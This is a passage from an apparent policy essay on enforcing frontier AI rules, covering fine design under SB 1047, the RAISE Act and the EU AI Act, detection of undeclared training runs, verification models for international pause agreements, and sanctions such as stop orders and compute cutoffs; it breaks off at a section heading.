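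Racing also weakens the case for harm-based fines. These fines allow a violation when the offender gains more than others lose, which makes sense if the gain is new wealth. But most of the $5 billion in this example would otherwise have gone to a competitor. The developer's customers might benefit from getting the model a little sooner, but society gains much less than the developer does.

So far the developer has kept its gain even after paying the fine. A regulator may also be able to take the gain away, for example by ordering the company to stop using a model or to delete it. The developer then profits only if it escapes detection, which has a probability of 1 − p, and the smallest fine that deters is

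F = g(1 − p)/p

In the original case this lowers the fine from $1.67 billion to $1.17 billion, and in the racing case from $16.7 billion to $11.7 billion. The reduction always equals the gain, so it makes the most difference when detection is likely. At a 90 percent chance of detection, the fine needed to deter a $500 million gain falls from $556 million to $56 million, while at 5 percent it falls only from $10 billion to $9.5 billion. The formula holds only if the regulator acts before the developer has benefited, because an order to withdraw a model cannot recover customers that a rival has already lost.

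### Fines tied to computing cost

California came close to adopting fines tied to the cost of a training run. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let the attorney general seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

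According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation would therefore have been at least $10 million for a newly trained model, and $100 million for a run costing $1 billion. The bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million.

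These maximums applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) reports that legislators added this restriction, and removed criminal penalties, after input from the technology industry. The restriction would have weakened deterrence more than the percentages suggest. If one violation in a hundred led to harm or an imminent threat, and the attorney general won every such case, the chance of a fine would be 1 percent, and a $100 million fine would deter only violations that gained the developer less than $1 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders, which might have worried developers more than the fines.

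The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), took a similar approach. It capped fines at 5 percent of computing cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, and it did not require harm. These rates were lower than SB 1047's, but they applied to the total cost of all the developer's frontier models. A company that had trained three models for $1 billion each could have been fined up to $150 million for a first violation, compared with $100 million under SB 1047 for a violation involving one of them.

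The New York bill took the total cost from the developer's own report to the attorney general. A company that reported half its true costs would have halved its maximum fine for every violation, including the false report. If it had reported nothing, a court might have had no figure to apply the percentage to. The bill required annual independent audits, which would have made it risky to understate costs seriously, but a regulator's own estimate would have been a safer basis for the fine.

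In the next version, the New York State Senate replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These equal 10 and 30 percent of the cost of a $100 million run, the smallest the bill covered, but only 1 and 3 percent of a $1 billion run. The later amendment that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million also changed the test for which developers the law covers from computing cost to annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster explains.

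### How to count the cost

A regulator can calculate computing cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and by a price per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, 200,000 chips running for 2,500 hours cost $1 billion. SB 1047 would have used the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training, so a developer with its own chips would have faced the same maximum fine as one that rented them, and neither could have lowered it by negotiating a discount.

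The fine depends on the hourly price the regulator uses. At $3 instead of $2, the same run would cost $1.5 billion, and a 10 percent fine would rise from $100 million to $150 million. New York's second version referred to average "published" prices, which are easier to check but may be higher than what large customers pay. Falling prices also reduce the fine for a given amount of computation. At the optimistic rental prices quoted earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered it.

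Deciding which work to include is harder. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) discuss this question for thresholds in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, but the same choices would determine the size of a cost-based fine. They would count everything a developer spends on computation for a project, including discarded versions of the model and the training of any larger "teacher" model whose outputs it learns from. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of a teacher model that had improved V3 considerably. A fine of 10 percent of the reported cost would have been less than $600,000.

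A later version of New York's bill, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), moved in the opposite direction by counting only the final training run. This is simpler to audit, but a developer could lower its total by shifting work into earlier experiments. By then the fines were fixed sums, so the change affected only which companies the bill covered.

Casper and colleagues would not count spending on work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. If it counted, a developer that spent more on safety would face a higher maximum under a cost-based fine. A company could abuse this exemption by relabelling ordinary development as safety work, since much safety work also makes a model more useful. Casper and colleagues would therefore require the developer to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

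### Choosing between the three bases

A flat fine is the easiest to administer because nobody has to calculate the amount, but it deters less as companies and training runs grow. A maximum of $1 million is 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million run and 0.1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run. The legislature has to pass another law to raise it.

Turnover is fairly easy to establish because it appears in a company's accounts, and a penalty set as a percentage of turnover rises as the company grows. However, turnover is a better measure of what a company can afford than of what it gains from a violation. At the European rate of 3 percent, a conglomerate with $300 billion in turnover would face a maximum penalty of $9 billion, even if AI made up a small part of its business. A start-up with $100 million in turnover would face a maximum of $3 million, though it might gain just as much from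 the violation. The AI Act reduces this problem by setting the maximum at €15 million where that is higher.

A fine based on computing cost applies even to a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold nothing. The developer can also estimate it before the run begins, when it is deciding whether to comply. But the cost of a run may have little to do with the gain from a violation. With a 30 percent detection probability, a fine of 10 percent of the run's cost deters only violations that would gain the developer less than 3 percent of that cost. More efficient training would also lower the fine without making the model safer.

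A legislature could combine these bases by setting the maximum at whichever is highest. It could also add a multiple of the developer's gain, if the regulator can prove that gain. In the illustrative case the multiple would have to be at least 3.3, so a penalty equal to the profit, or even twice the profit, would be too small.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit for people and firms liable for accidents, but it applies to fines too. If a developer has assets worth A and the chance of detection is p, a fine can deter only gains of up to pA. A start-up with $1 billion in assets and a 30 percent chance of detection will ignore the fine if it can gain more than $300 million. Raising the legal maximum from $1 billion to $10 billion would not change this.

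*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) called this the "deterrence trap". It is most likely to arise with violations that are profitable and hard to detect, because they require the largest fines. To deter the start-up from a $500 million violation, the regulator would need at least a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

These figures hold a developer's assets fixed. A profitable violation may leave the developer with more money to pay a fine, a complication that Polinsky and Shavell set aside for simplicity. But a start-up may have spent most of its cash on the training run by the time it is fined. Its remaining value may lie in its staff and its model, which a regulator cannot easily turn into money.

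A rich company can create the same problem deliberately by placing risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they found that the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit liability, and that the structure would prevent the state from collecting. A poorly funded subsidiary with an ordinary business purpose could still have shielded its parent.

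Another approach is to check a company's finances before it starts. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers rules that require firms to hold a minimum amount of wealth or insurance before they take part in a risky activity. Such rules can make firms more careful, but may exclude poorer firms whose work would have been worthwhile. Insurance helps if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and price the policy accordingly. If the insurer could not judge a developer's safeguards, insurance would weaken deterrence, because the insurer would pay for the developer's carelessness without being able to discourage it.

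Polinsky and Shavell also show that if a company or person cannot pay an adequate fine, adding a prison sentence may be worth its cost to the state. They would use prison only after the fine has reached its limit, because collecting fines is cheaper than running prisons.

### Why the largest possible fine may be too large

In the simplest version of the theory, the state should set every fine at the offender's entire wealth. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the state can raise the fine and spend less on detection while keeping the expected penalty the same, so it gets the same deterrence for less money. They add that many scholars find this result unrealistic. Several of the objections to it apply to AI developers.

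Raising a fine can lower the chance that an offender has to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that juries may be less willing to convict when the penalty is severe, and that offenders may work harder to avoid detection. Suppose the legislature in the illustrative case raises the fine from $600 million to $1.67 billion, and the detection probability falls from 30 to 10 percent as a result. The expected penalty then drops from $180 million to $167 million.

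The law also limits how far a fine can exceed the seriousness of the offence. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, the United States Constitution forbids excessive ones, and the later version of the RAISE Act in AGORA tied the amount to the severity of the violation. These limits conflict with the formula F = g/p, under which companies that are caught pay more because others escape. With a detection probability of 5 percent, a $500 million gain calls for a $10 billion fine, and a court may well refuse to impose 20 times what the developer gained. Developers will anticipate this, and if they expect courts to impose a fifth of the maximum fine, a $600 million maximum deters only gains below $36 million when the detection probability is 30 percent.

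Heavy fines may also discourage work that is safe and lawful. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter against the RAISE Act, objected that tying fines to computing costs "penalizes the very resources that drive AI research and development". This overstates what the fine does, since a developer that obeyed the law would owe nothing however much it spent on computing. The objection is stronger if the law's requirements are vague. The first version of the act prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and an honest developer could not be sure how a court would interpret that phrase.

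Suppose a developer that obeys the law still has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly fined $1.67 billion. Its expected cost is $33 million, which might lead it to cancel a useful project or spend money on legal protection instead of safety. Stigler points out that such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a company can be punished even if it obeys the law. In the illustrative case, the fine needed would rise from $1.67 billion to about $1.79 billion. Clear duties reduce both problems. For example, a developer can be certain that it has filed a report on time, so even a large fine for missing the deadline should not discourage safe research.

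### Leaving a reason to stop

Very heavy fines for minor violations can encourage worse ones. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so "had just as well take $5,000". He calls the effect of each increase in punishment marginal deterrence. He argues that expected penalties should rise with the gain from the offence, so that an offender never profits by choosing a larger offence over a smaller one.

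A developer that misses the deadline to report a training run could find itself in the thief's position. If the fine for reporting late is the same as the fine for hiding the run permanently, the developer has little reason to come forward, since it might pay nothing if it stays silent. To give it a reason to report, the expected penalty for concealment has to exceed the fine for a late report by at least as much as the developer gains from concealment. A regulator can raise the expected penalty by increasing the fine for concealment, and also by investigating suspected concealment more persistently, as Stigler expects the state to do with larger crimes.

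A low maximum makes it difficult to grade fines by severity. If the worst violation carries a fine of $1 million, a fair fine for a late report may be a few thousand dollars, which a large developer would hardly notice. The AI Act allows a wider range, so the Commission can fine a company lightly for a late notice and still threaten one that refuses to withdraw a dangerous model with a fine of 3 percent of its turnover.

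Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law, unlike California's, also sets a higher maximum penalty for repeated violations. One reason for leniency toward a first offence, according to Stigler, is that it may have been almost accidental. Repetition also makes detection more likely. If the regulator has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation each time, it has an 83 percent chance of catching at least one of five.

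Stigler notes that this gives criminals a strong incentive to offend rarely and for very large sums. A developer in a race may need only one unsafe run to take the lead. It would then face a single 30 percent chance of detection and, if caught, the lower maximum penalty for a first violation.

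## How likely a violation is to be detected, and how soon

In the formula for the smallest fine that deters, doubling the probability of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. Research on crime suggests that detection matters more in practice. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) found that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences show a modest one at most. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. Most of these studies concern individuals and street crime, so they are only indirect evidence about companies that train AI models.

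### Certainty and severity

In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin describes some of the studies behind this conclusion. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two qualifying convictions faced a far longer sentence for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of similar people with only one qualifying conviction. In Florida, offending hardly changed when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. By contrast, in a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a punishment has to be unpleasant to deter, but that making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence.

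One explanation is that an arrest damages a person's social and economic standing, whatever sentence follows. Companies may face similar damage. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Department of Justice research summary, says that sanctions and regulatory action also threaten a company's reputation, which can be a powerful deterrent.

Raising a maximum fine of $1 million might still deter a good deal, even though severity had a weak effect in these studies. Nagin's evidence concerns increases in punishments that were already harsh, and $1 million is not harsh for a developer with billions in revenue.

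The evidence on companies is thinner. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections and warning letters, had a significant deterrent effect on companies. The results varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures deterred more consistently. These findings are consistent with companies responding to oversight, but they do not isolate the effect of a higher chance of detection.

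Even in a heavily supervised field, regulators and others miss many violations. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It bases this on former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought extra scrutiny to the companies it had audited, and compares the frauds found under that scrutiny with the usual number. If the same detection rate held for unsafe training runs, a fine would have to be at least three times the developer's gain to deter violations. However, public companies have outside auditors and investors who look for fraud, and AI regulators cannot yet rely on equivalents everywhere.

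A violation that is discovered may still go unpunished. If a regulator has a 60 percent chance of finding a violation, a 70 percent chance of proving what it finds and a 70 percent chance of then imposing a fine, the overall probability of a fine is only 29 percent. The developer may estimate this probability quite differently. According to a review of deterrence research by NSI (2024), a research consultancy, perceived and actual risk often differ greatly, and behaviour mostly follows perceived risk.

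### What the evidence can show

A regulator may need to detect a false figure for a declared run, a run the developer never declared, or a breach of a safety duty during a declared run. No single source of evidence is enough to detect all three.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer records | Size of the run, chips and hours, safety tests | Anything the developer omitted or falsified |
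| Cloud and chip data | Who owns or rents chips, how many and for how long | What the chips computed |
| Power use and satellite images | That a large computing facility probably exists | Which model it trains, or whether it trains one at all |
| Inspections and audits | Whether records match the equipment, the code and what staff report | Unknown sites and events that left no trace |
| Whistleblowers | Falsified records, skipped tests, secret projects | Violations known only to loyal staff |

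### Checking the size of a declared run

The simplest check is to compare the developer's figures with each other. The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute based on either the hardware or the model's design, but a regulator could ask for both. A developer that understated the number of chips would then also have to understate the size of the model or the amount of data to make the two estimates match. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, developers must keep records of how they made their estimate.

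Outside records make a false figure harder to defend. Suppose a developer reports a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. Its cloud provider's records show that it rented 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 60 days. At peak speed, these chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the reported run would have averaged only 15 percent of peak speed, below the usual 20 to 60 percent. The regulator would have grounds to investigate but no proof, because the developer might have used some of the chips for failed experiments or for serving customers.

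To settle the matter, the regulator would need evidence of what the chips computed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how countries could obtain such evidence from each other without exposing secret models or data. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three would use technology:

- security features in the chips would record traces of their activity;
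- network taps would intercept data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work;
- sensors would measure signals such as power use, while a separate, trusted group of chips repeated parts of the declared computation to see whether the results matched.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them.

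Baker and colleagues expect that countries could circumvent the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The other layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on published research and 18 expert interviews rather than a trial of the whole system. It assumes that the violator is a state determined to hide its activity. A national regulator dealing with a company has an easier task, since it may be able to demand documents and question staff under threat of penalties.

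### Finding an undeclared run

An undeclared run may take place in a known data centre or a hidden one. Inspectors can compare a known data centre's total capacity with the work its users have declared. If the chips were busy 90 percent of the time and the declared work accounts for only 60 percent, the remaining 30 percent needs an explanation. A company subject to current laws would probably find it easier to leave a run in a known data centre off its declaration than to build a secret facility. A government breaking an international agreement has more resources to build a secret facility.

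*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how small a hidden facility can be before searchers are likely to miss it. It reviews what satellites, aircraft, power records and other sources could reveal about facilities with the computing capacity of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. If operators don't deliberately conceal their facilities, searchers could find most of those with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s (around 10 megawatts of power) or more, but smaller ones are much harder to detect.

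Whether a facility can be recognised from the outside depends largely on its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Power records have a similar limitation. An electricity company can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but that load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

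The figure of 10,000 rests mainly on one open analysis of satellite images. Its image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size. Four cases are too few to establish a precise limit, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that intelligence agencies or more thorough searches might find smaller sites.

The estimate is much less reassuring if someone is actively hiding facilities. The paper concludes that searchers could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Chip sales give only a loose upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted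 for.

A developer could complete a regulated training run in a facility with 10,000 H100s, which satellites might miss. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would complete 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in about 29 days. They would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from production through resale instead of searching for data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory they require, so inspectors could monitor production. Tracking would prevent new chips from disappearing into secret facilities, but inspectors would still have to find chips that left the factory before tracking began.

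Whistleblowers can reveal facilities that leave few physical signs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $1 million fine would provide a reward of at most $300,000, which might not compensate a well-paid researcher for the risk to their career. Larger fines would also allow larger rewards, which might make detection more likely.

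### Finding a breached safety duty

A regulator that knows the exact size of a run may still not know whether the developer carried out its safety duties. If a developer skips a test for dangerous abilities, its electricity use will hardly change. The useful evidence is in test results, code, internal messages and staff recollections. A regulator can repeat a test on the finished model, but a satisfactory result does not show that the developer ran the test before release.

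Scher lists 28 mechanisms for monitoring a ban on certain AI research, several of which could also be used to monitor compliance with ordinary safety duties. Full-time auditors could work inside a company, as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could be required to sign a statement that the company is following the rules, so that more people would have to cooperate to make a false statement. AI systems could search a company's code for signs of a breach, but inspectors would need to make sure that the search covered all the code and that nobody had manipulated the system.

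Audits work best when duties are specific. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran a promised test on a given date, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether it tested the model hard enough. Vague duties lower the probability of detection even when the regulator has full access, because it may see exactly what the developer did and still be unable to prove a breach.

The frequency of checks determines how soon a regulator can discover a violation. Under a yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, a violation just after one audit may go unnoticed until the next. Resident inspectors might discover it within days, while there is still time to stop the run. The delay matters less if the penalty is a fine, provided the regulator can still prove the violation and the company can still pay.

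### A model of detection and timing

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much monitoring would deter cheating on an agreement to pause advanced AI. The agreement is between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each can keep to the pause or secretly continue development. Gan assigns the possible outcomes these values, in arbitrary units:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
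|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The values combine the benefits of surviving and of controlling advanced AI with the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets this risk at 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Both countries prefer a mutual pause, worth 2.5 to each, to a race, worth 1.0 to each. But without monitoring, both race, because each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing is worth 3.2 rather than 2.5, and if the other advances, it is worth 1.0 rather than 0.6.

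Monitoring changes this result by giving the other country a chance to respond. Suppose that the follower cheats. If the leader finds out in time, it resumes development and both countries receive 1.0. If it does not, the follower receives 3.2. With q as the probability of timely detection, cheating is no better than keeping to the agreement if

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

The smallest q that satisfies this condition is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. A fairly low probability is enough because the follower would gain only 0.7 by cheating successfully but would lose 1.5 if the leader found out. The threat also has to be credible, and in this example it is, because a leader that discovers cheating does better by resuming development (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

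In Gan's analysis, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader has 12 months to discover the cheating. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 percent chance within 12 months requires a rate of about 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average.

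The 12-month window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that each country's stock of computing power doubles every six months even though neither is using it to develop more capable AI, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The follower would need 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two. To keep the probability of timely detection at 32 percent, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively, which costs more. In Gan's baseline, from month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the agreement. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never enter the agreement if monitoring cost twice as much.

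These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and the model has no false alarms. If successful cheating were worth 5.0 instead of 3.2, the required detection probability would rise from 32 to 62.5 percent. In the model, governments also respond to detected cheating by resuming a race, whereas a company would expect a fine or an order from a regulator.

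### Deterring a violation and preventing it

At the 32 percent threshold, monitoring deters a country that weighs its options as the model assumes, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success. A government might cheat because it underestimates the risk of detection or values a lead more than its rival thinks.

Prevention requires much more monitoring than deterrence. Under Gan's formula, reducing the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent requires about 0.19 findings per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. Neither country would accept more than about 0.056 findings per month, which would still leave a cheat with a 51 percent chance of success over 12 months.

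A large enough fine can deter a developer that has a 30 percent chance of being caught, but a developer that goes ahead anyway has a 70 percent chance of escaping the penalty. That may be acceptable when the violation is a late report or a missing document, but it is a serious weakness if one unsafe run could cause irreversible harm, because the fine does nothing to stop a run already in progress.

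To stop a run, the regulator has to detect it before it ends. At the rate that gives Gan's follower a 32 percent chance of detection in 12 months, a three-month training run has only about a 9 percent chance of being detected while it is under way. A regulator that can also impose a fine years later has much longer to find the violation, so monitoring that is almost useless for stopping runs may still be adequate to deter them.

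### How a fixed threshold erodes

Technical progress makes both deterrence and prevention harder if the threshold stays the same. Suppose every year better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability. After three years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵. The facility with 10,000 H100s could complete the run in about 36 days instead of 290, leaving less time to find it. The run would also fall below the American threshold, so in California the developer could carry it out openly.

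Better chips shrink the physical signs of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt facility would have about ten times its current computing capacity. A search that could detect only facilities of at least 10 megawatts would therefore miss much larger runs than it does today.

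Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model, also makes a run harder to find because each site can be smaller than a single large data centre. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little for power use to reveal it reliably. Distributing a run does not reduce its total computation, so it does not take the run below a threshold based on total operations.

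Some research that advances AI uses far too little computation to reach any current threshold. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ operations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters. This research is lawful under the compute-based rules in force today, but it can reduce the computation needed for a later, more dangerous run.

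Supporters of thresholds reply that thresholds can still identify the most advanced developers. Scher notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers at the frontier still need large, more visible runs to test them. Erben and colleagues consider thresholds better than the other measures available before release. They would use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer review, and would update it regularly. They also recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to a model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it, which would leave developers fewer ways to stay below the threshold.

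This answers the objection if the purpose is to supervise the leading companies. It is less convincing if the purpose is to keep anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, because a smaller developer may reach that capability a few years later with much less computation. A threshold that selects only the leading models has to rise as training budgets grow, while *How to Catch a GPU* argues that one meant to contain dangerous capabilities has to fall over time.

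A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous runs, but it also covers smaller facilities, which are harder to find. Supporters of international controls answer that tracking each new chip from the factory works for facilities of any size. Scher would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and guesses that a criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative. It depends on researchers believing the authorities would enforce the ban, even though much of the work needs only a few chips.

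## Fines, stop orders, loss of compute and prison terms

A developer that has decided to break a rule can pay a fine and carry on, but it cannot train the model if it loses its chips. Criminologists use the term incapacitation for sanctions that prevent violations by taking away the means to commit them. Deterrence, by contrast, works only if the developer expects the sanction and changes its plans.

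Suppose a developer in a race would gain $5 billion from an unsafe run, and the regulator has a 30 percent chance of discovering the run before it ends. A $1 billion fine would not prevent the run, because the expected penalty is only $300 million. If the regulator can stop the runs it discovers, the developer will probably still try, but three in ten attempts will fail.

The table shows what is typical of each sanction, though the details depend on the law.

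| Sanction | Who bears it | How soon it can act | Effect on the gain | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine | Shareholders | Often years later | Adds a cost | A breach |
| Daily fine | Shareholders | Soon after discovery | Adds a cost until the breach ends | A continuing breach |
| Stop order | The project | Days | Prevents the gain if it comes in time | A likely breach or a danger |
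| Market exclusion | Sales in one market | Weeks or months | Removes the gain from that market | A breach or an unsafe product |
| Loss of chips or cloud services | Current or future runs | Hours for cloud services, months or years for new chips | Prevents later gains | A breach, and who controls the chips |
| Deletion of the model | Products built on the model | After a case | Removes most of it, unless copies survive | That the model resulted from the breach |
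| Forfeiture | Owners, sometimes lenders | After a case, or earlier if a court freezes assets | Removes money or equipment | A link between the asset and the breach |
| Ban on individuals | Managers or researchers | After a case | Leaves it with the company | Personal responsibility |
| Prison | Managers or researchers | Years | Leaves it with the company | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
| Dissolution | Owners, staff and customers | Years | Ends the company, but others may acquire its assets | A serious offence by the company |

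### Single and daily fines

A single fine leaves the developer with its model, chips and staff. It is the easiest sanction to impose late, since a fine paid three years after the violation still hurts, and the easiest to undo, since a court can order a refund. It fails to deter when the gain from an unsafe run is too large, detection is too unlikely or the company is too poor to pay.

A daily fine charges the developer for each day a breach continues. Once the regulator has discovered the breach, even a moderate fine may be enough to make the developer file a missing document, because it can no longer hope to escape notice. A daily fine is less effective against a training run that is nearly complete, because fewer days of fines remain to offset the value of finishing. If finishing an unsafe run is worth $500 million to a developer and 30 days remain, the fine has to exceed about $17 million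 a day. With ten days left, it has to exceed $50 million a day. The minimum of $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would total only $10 million over those ten days.

A legislature can avoid this problem by charging the daily fine until the developer corrects the breach, for example by doing the missing tests, rather than until the run ends. At $5 million a day, a developer that kept an untested model would pay $500 million over 100 days.

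### Orders to stop a run

A stop order can work on a company that wouldn't be deterred by any fine it could afford, but it has to come quickly, since leading training runs last only two to four months. A court can issue one before deciding the whole case. In the United States, a judge considering a preliminary injunction generally asks whether the applicant is likely to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and how an order would affect the other side and the public. A regulator could meet this standard with less evidence than it would need for a final judgment.

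Some proposals would let an authority stop a run without proving any breach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely. It would allow an international technical body to pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would instead tie the order to a breach that is easy to prove, such as failure to notify the government in advance.

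Stopping a training run by mistake is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 idle chips cost $9.6 million a day, so a two-week stop could waste about $134 million, less whatever the developer earned by using the chips for other work. This is a reason to allow quick appeals and to check plans before a run starts, when a delay costs less.

A developer still has a partly trained model after a stop order, because developers regularly save copies, known as checkpoints, during training. If the regulator stops a 90-day run on day 70, the developer has a model trained with more than three-quarters of the planned computation and may be able to fine-tune it into a useful product. The order therefore has to cover the use of checkpoints as well as further training.

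A stop order also depends on the developer obeying it. A court can punish disobedience with further fines or imprisonment, but these penalties again rely on deterrence. A run can be stopped against the developer's will only if someone else controls the chips or the power supply.

### Cutting off chips and cloud services

Many developers rent their chips, so a regulator can send orders to the cloud provider as well as the developer. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of the most advanced models. They build on an earlier proposal under which providers would keep records, verify customers' activities and in some cases enforce the rules. A provider can close an account within hours, and it has less reason than the developer to resist an order because it has no stake in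 the developer winning the race.

Loss of compute is a much weaker sanction against a company that owns its data centres, as several of the largest developers do. A regulator could forbid such a company to buy more chips, but the company would keep the ones it has. The ban would hurt gradually, as rivals moved to newer hardware. It might therefore deter a developer that plans several generations of models, while doing little to stop a run already in progress.

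*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. Its proposal would also allow sanctions against data centres responsible for an illegal run, depending on how culpable they were. This would give providers a reason to examine suspicious customers, including a company that might be renting chips for a banned developer.

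Cutting off all of a developer's computing power would also shut down services for customers who had done nothing wrong. A narrower order would forbid training but let the developer keep running its existing models. To enforce it, the regulator or provider would have to distinguish training from running models. Scher and colleagues consider this the first task of chip monitoring, but expect inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

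### Exclusion from a market

A government can ban the sale of a model in its market, as the European Commission can by restricting or withdrawing the model. The ban removes only the profit from that market. If a model is likely to earn $2 billion, a fifth of it in Europe, a European ban would cost the developer $400 million and leave it with $1.6 billion. The developer may also keep using the model internally, so the risks of theft and loss of control remain.

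The ban is hard to enforce if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because users can then download and run the model without buying anything. It works best against a developer that sells access through its own servers and depends on large business customers, who are unlikely to risk using an illegal service.

### Deleting the trained model

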